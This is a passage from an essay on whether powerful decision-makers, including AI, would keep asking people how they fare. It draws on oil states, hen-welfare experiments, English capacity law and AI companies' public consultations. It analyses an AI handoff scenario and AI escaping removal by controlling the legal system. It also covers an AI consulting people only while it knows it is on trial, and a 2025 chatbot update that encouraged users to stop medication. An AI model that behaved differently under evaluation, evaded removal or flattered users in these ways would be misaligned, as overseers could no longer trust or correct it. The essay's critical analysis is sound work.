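If AI came to fund governments, as some researchers expect, AI revenue would resemble oil revenue in that the state would not need most of its people to earn it. The model would then predict less press freedom in undemocratic countries. The lack of any effect in mature democracies is only partly reassuring, because people in democracies with oil still work and pay taxes, and their governments still depend on them.

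The comparison with oil is imperfect because data centres need more from a government than oil wells do. They depend on reliable electricity, skilled staff and courts that enforce contracts. A ruler who lived on AI revenue would therefore still want to identify incompetent officials, but mainly those whose work affected that revenue. For example, the ruler might dismiss an official over a power cut at a data centre but never hear about a power cut at a village clinic.

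AI could also replace the press as a way to watch officials. Suppose AI inspectors report only to the ruler, cannot take bribes, and recover half of what a free press would add to tax revenue. The ruler can then expect 11.5 + *R* with censorship, and will allow a free press only if *R* is below 2, compared with 17 without the inspectors. If the inspectors recover as much as a free press would, the ruler in this example will prefer censorship even with no oil or AI revenue.

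But these results depend on the ruler's fear of losing power. If AI made a ruler impossible to remove, the 10 percent risk would disappear and a free press would no longer be dangerous. A secure ruler might then tolerate far more criticism than Zhivkov did. But if people's work no longer affected its revenue, and it had better ways to check on its officials, it would not need their complaints for its own purposes, and would pay attention to them only if it wanted to know how people were living.

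## Whether good intentions keep consultation going

A decision-maker that wants people to fare well, as premise 5 requires, might still stop asking them how they are faring because it trusts its own judgement more than theirs or thinks that asking takes too long.

### The case for letting AI decide

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that people should eventually let AI make most high-stakes decisions. The author, a pseudonymous blogger who wrote the essay while visiting the research organisation Forethought, is thinking of AI systems that reflect carefully on ethics and change their values when they meet a better argument. The case has four main steps:

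1. AI can be more virtuous than people, because designers choose its moral aims, whereas evolution was indifferent to morality.
2. AI will understand hard problems better than people do, and will decide fast enough to keep up with very rapid technological change.
3. Almost every past society made terrible moral mistakes, so ours is probably making some too. AI advice would not be enough to correct them, because people tend to ignore moral conclusions that they find strange.
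4. Decisions would therefore turn out better if AI made them than if people kept the final say.

On this view, a human veto would be like letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. But Bentham's Bulldog would hand over power only to an AI that had passed several tests. People should have strong evidence that it is not hiding other aims. It should be excellent at philosophy, have stable preferences, remain willing to revise its values, and have done well with smaller decisions, such as running a company.

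The obvious objection is that this would disenfranchise people. Bentham's Bulldog replies that perhaps only the quality of decisions matters, not who makes them. Nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer treatment must have a say in which treatments researchers develop, and most voters know little about what they are voting on. The blogger does not claim to settle the matter, but finds it plausible that democratic participation is valuable only for its results.

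The cancer comparison supports letting experts decide, but not leaving patients out. A patient can tell that a drug makes her too sick to eat without knowing how it works, just as the wearer of Dewey's shoe can tell that it pinches without knowing how to fix it. If participation is valuable for its results, better information is one of them. An AI could accept the whole argument for a handoff and still ask people about their own lives.

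But it might not give their answers much weight. Bentham's Bulldog expects nearly all future minds to be digital, so their combined welfare would matter far more than human welfare. People's acceptance of a policy would be poor evidence of how digital minds were faring under it. The blogger also expects people to neglect these minds, as most people now neglect the suffering of wild animals.

As a compromise, humans could keep control of the solar system and a large share of resources, while AI decided what happened in the rest of the universe. People who care mainly about life near Earth would lose little. But they would have to trust the AI to keep the bargain when they could no longer enforce it.

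Some readers thought the wrong people would end up in charge. One argued that whoever could rewrite the AI systems would control every institution at once. Bentham's Bulldog replied that systems controlled by a company or state would presumably not be virtuous. The reader answered that a company could build virtuous systems to win people's trust, then seize control of them after the handoff. The essay suggests requiring AI systems from several companies to agree on a plan, but the reader thought a few conspirators could manipulate them all.

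Other readers doubted that anyone could check whether an AI was good at ethics, since philosophers disagree about the right answers. Another questioned whether an AI would know what people value. This reader had voted for Britain to leave the European Union and kept meeting people who tried to explain the reasons for that vote and always got them wrong. Someone else suggested a comprehensive census of people's values, which would itself be an enormous consultation.

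### Letting hens choose their floor

Hens cannot strike, vote or sue, so fear gives nobody a reason to ask what they want. In 1964 Ruth Harrison's book *Animal Machines* described hens crowded into cages without fresh air or sunlight. According to the animal-welfare scientist Ian Duncan, the public outrage led the British government to set up a committee under Professor Rogers Brambell. The committee's *Report of the Technical Committee to enquire into the Welfare of Animals* (1965) advised against fine-wire cage floors.

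In 1973 Hughes and Black let hens choose between floors, and the hens preferred the fine wire. A likely reason is that a finer mesh supports a hen's foot at more points. The committee had meant well and studied the subject, but it had to guess how a floor felt to a hen. The hens' choice was also unusually trustworthy evidence, because hens do not exaggerate their dislikes to influence a decision.

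Choices can also show how much an animal wants something. Dawkins (1981), in *Priorities in the cage size and flooring preferences of domestic hens*, reported that hens preferred larger cages to smaller ones and loose litter to wire. To reach litter, they would enter a cage so small that they could hardly turn around. A committee that asked only about space would have missed that litter mattered more to the hens.

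Hens' preferences can mislead in some of the same ways as people's. *Do hens suffer in battery cages?* (1977) found no preference between a battery cage and a large pen when hens could move freely between the two. The hens clearly preferred an outdoor run to a cage, but what they were used to strongly influenced their choice. An experimenter who tested only the pen, or only hens that had never been outside, might have concluded that cages were fine.

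Learning what hens wanted did not quickly change how farmers kept them. When a member of Parliament complained about the delay in acting on the Brambell report, the agriculture minister replied that he had to assess the science and the effects on the industry, and that the matter should not be rushed (Hansard, the official record). A member of a later parliamentary committee explained that it would not recommend rules that put only British producers at a trading disadvantage (Hansard, 1982). The government continued to rely on voluntary codes.

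By 1997 about 32 million hens in Britain lived in battery cages. The government's Farm Animal Welfare Council accepted that the cages arguably caused frustration and suffering, according to Farmers Weekly's *Report calls for pan-European phasing out of hen batteries* (1997). It proposed raising the minimum space for each hen from 450 to 600 square centimetres, but only if farmers elsewhere in Europe had to do the same. The European Union, which then included Britain, banned the cages in 2012. Farmers could still use larger "enriched" cages. Two veterinary associations set out the requirements for these in a paper on housing hens (BVA and BVPA, 2026).

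Enriched cages must include some litter, which fits the preferences of the hens in the 1981 experiments, though it is hard to say how much those experiments influenced the law. Researchers may have kept testing hens' preferences out of curiosity and concern. But it took public outrage to start the official inquiry, and it took a law that also covered Britain's competitors to end the old cages, 47 years after the committee reported.

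### Patients who cannot decide for themselves

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires doctors and carers to act in a person's best interests when deciding for adults who cannot decide for themselves. To determine those interests, they must consider the person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, as far as they can reasonably discover them. They must also consult relatives and carers where practicable. If a patient needs serious treatment and has nobody suitable to consult, the health service must normally appoint an independent advocate.

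The Supreme Court explained what this requires in *Aintree v James* (2013). David James went into hospital in 2012 and became critically ill after an infection. He depended on a ventilator and could no longer make decisions about his treatment. The hospital asked a court to declare that doctors could lawfully withhold resuscitation, kidney treatment and certain drugs for failing circulation if he got worse. His family objected because he still enjoyed their visits, they said, and they believed he would want to be treated.

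The trial judge, Peter Jackson, refused the hospital's request. He thought the treatments might still give James a life he would find worthwhile, even if he never recovered his health. But James deteriorated, and later that month the Court of Appeal allowed the doctors to withhold treatment. He died on the last day of the year.

His widow appealed, and the Supreme Court held that the trial judge had approached the question correctly. Lady Hale wrote that decision-makers should consider a patient's welfare in the widest sense and try to see things from the patient's point of view. The Court of Appeal had been wrong to ask what a reasonable patient would think, but it had reached the right result because James was much worse by then. Lady Hale added that a patient's wishes need not prevail, since even patients who can decide for themselves cannot always have the treatment they want.

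The trial judge learned from James's family how much he still got out of his life, which medical tests could not show. Their evidence affected the decision for a few weeks, until his condition changed. In a 2015 case, *Wye Valley NHS Trust v B*, a patient's own words had a more lasting effect. A 73-year-old man with a severe mental illness refused to let surgeons amputate part of his infected leg, although doctors expected him to die without the operation. Jackson visited him in hospital, listened to his reasons, and ruled that an amputation would not be in his best interests.

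The doctors in both cases presumably wanted to help their patients. The law required them to consider more than their own view of what would help, and gave judges the final say when people disagreed. But the duty to consult did not always work in practice. In 2014 a House of Lords committee found that many professionals did not know or understand the Act, and that cultures of paternalism and risk aversion were hindering its implementation. If a patient's relatives never objected, a judge might never have checked whether anyone had asked what the patient wanted.

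### What AI companies have asked the public

AI companies are consulting the public while people can still stop buying their products or press governments to regulate them. These consultations show how far a company will let the answers influence it, though its willingness may come partly from that pressure rather than from goodwill.

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot. They ranked four possible replies to each and explained their choices. An AI model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

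The 80 percent figure may overstate how well the rules matched public opinion. Developers had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so its rankings may have matched people's for reasons other than the rules. OpenAI also chose the requests and required participants to read English.

OpenAI adopted some of the changes the answers suggested, deferred others, and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible. It was less willing to change its highest-priority rules, so the public had the least influence over the rules that users and developers cannot override. OpenAI was cautious partly because participants had judged individual replies without considering wider dangers, such as the use of AI for large-scale political persuasion. But it did not go back and ask them about those dangers, or check that its final proposals matched what they had meant.

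OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that various kinds of public feedback have led to many changes to the Spec since 2024, though OpenAI staff still approve the final text. One reason the company gives for consulting people even about a very intelligent model is that intelligence alone does not determine how to trade one value against another. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have nothing specific to debate, and the model would settle the details. Bentham's Bulldog would welcome that if the model were good enough at ethics.

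Other companies have organised discussions as well as surveys. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a November 2025 forum in which 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part. Participants were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial matters, but became more open to it if users had to approve an action before it was final. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing.

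That second preference, which also appears in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, slightly supports consultation over prediction. Neither the lab nor Meta names a product or policy that changed because of the forum, although the lab plans another with more companies. Meta also held a forum that month on AI wearables such as smart glasses, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reported on it the following June.

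Anthropic has asked far more people, but mostly about broader matters. For the company's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, its AI interviewer talked to Claude users about their hopes and fears in December 2025. The interviewer reached 80,508 people in 159 countries within seven days, according to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*. These answers could influence many decisions, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether they had changed any particular one.

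The company had earlier asked for specific rules. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) drew on about 1,000 Americans, who voted on principles for a chatbot or proposed their own. Anthropic later used a principle about disability rights from that exercise in training Claude 3. Askell, Carlsmith et al. (2026) wrote the current rules, *Claude's Constitution*, with help from several Claude models and comments from colleagues and outside reviewers. Anthropic has since begun discussions with philosophers, clergy, lawyers and others, and hopes these might inform the constitution.

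The fastest change came from people nobody had consulted. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained online that it was encouraging people to stop taking their medication and endorsing conspiracy theories. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*). The company had not spotted the problem in advance, so the complaints gave it new information. They were also embarrassing, and users could have switched to a competitor. Dai and colleagues point out that a less newsworthy fault, or one that affected fewer people, might not have attracted enough attention.

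### What wears consultation down

AI is making it much cheaper to ask people questions. A citizens' assembly, in which members of the public meet to discuss policy, often has only 100 to 200 participants and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*. Their AI interviewer completed more than 90 interviews of 45 minutes each in two days.

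Understanding the answers can still take a lot of work. When OpenAI compared two ways of turning answers into rules, a human researcher inferred that people would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this, but the researcher could not have read answers from millions of people. As companies ask more people, they may pay less attention to what each person means.

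They may also start to value consultation for how it makes people feel. Fulay and colleagues asked 181 people to consider policies such as a higher minimum wage, then told each of them about decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who had explored other people's experiences, including recordings of their voices, trusted the process more and thought it more legitimate. This could help people live with decisions they dislike. But a company that judged its consultations by participants' satisfaction could keep raising that satisfaction without changing any decisions.

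Finding time for consultation is harder than finding money for it. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* warns that companies are already settling how much freedom to give agents by releasing them while people debate the question. OpenAI usually writes its rules for models no more than about three months ahead. The report on Meta's forum on wearables appeared seven months after the forum, and a consultation that slow would come too late to influence such rules. Bentham's Bulldog expects decisions to speed up so much that keeping a human involved could be dangerous.

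A decision-maker who is sure of what people want may see no reason to ask them, since even a small rate of wrong answers can make it better to ignore the answers. An organisation that keeps finding broad agreement with its rules may conclude that it already knows what people want. If it then stops asking, it will no longer discover its mistakes. If nobody had let hens choose for themselves, the Brambell committee's advice about wire would have seemed just as sensible for decades.

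Competition can stop consultation even among companies that care only about their users. Suppose two companies share 100 users. Consulting the public improves a company's product but delays its release. If only one company consults, the other wins 80 of the users. Otherwise, they get 50 each. Each company believes its own product does each user 10 units of good with consultation and 8 without, while its rival's product does only 4 with consultation and 2 without. The table shows the total good to all users, as one company sees it.

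| | Rival consults | Rival does not consult |
|---|---|---|
| Company consults | 700 | 360 |
| Company does not consult | 720 | 500 |

The company does better by not consulting, whatever its rival does, because it thinks it is saving users from a worse product. The rival reasons the same way, so neither consults, although each would have preferred both to consult (700 instead of 500). If the two products are in fact equally good, users get 800 units when they could have had 1,000.

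The result depends on how much worse each company believes its rival's product is. If each believed the gap was 4 units instead of 6, it would consult as long as it expected its rival to do so. If each believed the gap was less than about 1.3 units, it would consult whatever it expected its rival to do. The British advisers who wanted all of Europe to give hens more space faced a similar problem, because a rule that applied only in Britain could have driven egg production to countries that still allowed smaller cages.

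Austin (2026) argues in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that financial and political incentives push both AI companies and American officials to go faster, whatever the public wants. Austin cites a poll in which 86 percent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. In this case, decision-makers already had the public's answer, so asking again would not have solved the problem.

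### Commitments that could hold it in place

A rule that applies to every competitor removes the advantage of not consulting. In the example, companies that think their rivals are 4 units worse will consult if they are confident that the others will too, so a public promise might be enough. Companies that think their rivals are 6 units worse would break such a promise unless someone enforced it.

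Leading AI companies are setting up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a joint body to coordinate safety testing and incident reports. They modelled it on the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. Austin objects that the brokers' system works because a government agency oversees it, whereas nobody would oversee the AI companies' version. A promise to consult the public through such a body would have the same weakness.

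Under the Mental Capacity Act, a doctor must consider a patient's wishes even if she is sure that she knows best, and a court can examine whether she did. She does not have to do whatever the patient wants, so the Act fits the informational argument well. A similar rule could require an AI government to record what people said about a decision and explain why it went ahead despite their objections. OpenAI has voluntarily done something like this by publishing its participants' answers and acknowledging that it rejected some proposals.

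Companies could also decide in advance what they will do if enough people report the same harm. Dai and colleagues propose a permanent system through which anyone affected by an AI product can report a problem. Whoever runs the system combines the reports and acts when they show a pattern, for instance by restoring an earlier version of a chatbot. American health agencies already collect reports of vaccine side effects this way. If the company ran the system itself, it could set the threshold for action high enough to avoid acting, but a government or charity could run it instead.

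*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Independence would protect the assembly if a company lost interest in the public's views, but the company could still ignore those views unless governments gave the assembly some authority.

Hens and patients had no leverage themselves, but voters and campaigners pressed governments on the hens' behalf, and relatives and judges could challenge the doctors. If AI left everyone without leverage, nobody outside the system could enforce a duty to consult. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a legal process for taking power back from AI, similar to a constitutional convention. But handing over power would also give AI control of the legal system, so AI would interpret and enforce the rules for its own removal.

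People could test beforehand whether an AI would keep consulting them. Bentham's Bulldog already wants AI to prove itself on smaller decisions, and such a trial could include people whose complaints the AI was free to ignore. If it kept asking them and sometimes changed its plans in response, that would be some evidence that it wanted to know. The evidence would be weaker if the AI could tell it was on trial, because it might then be consulting people only to win more power.
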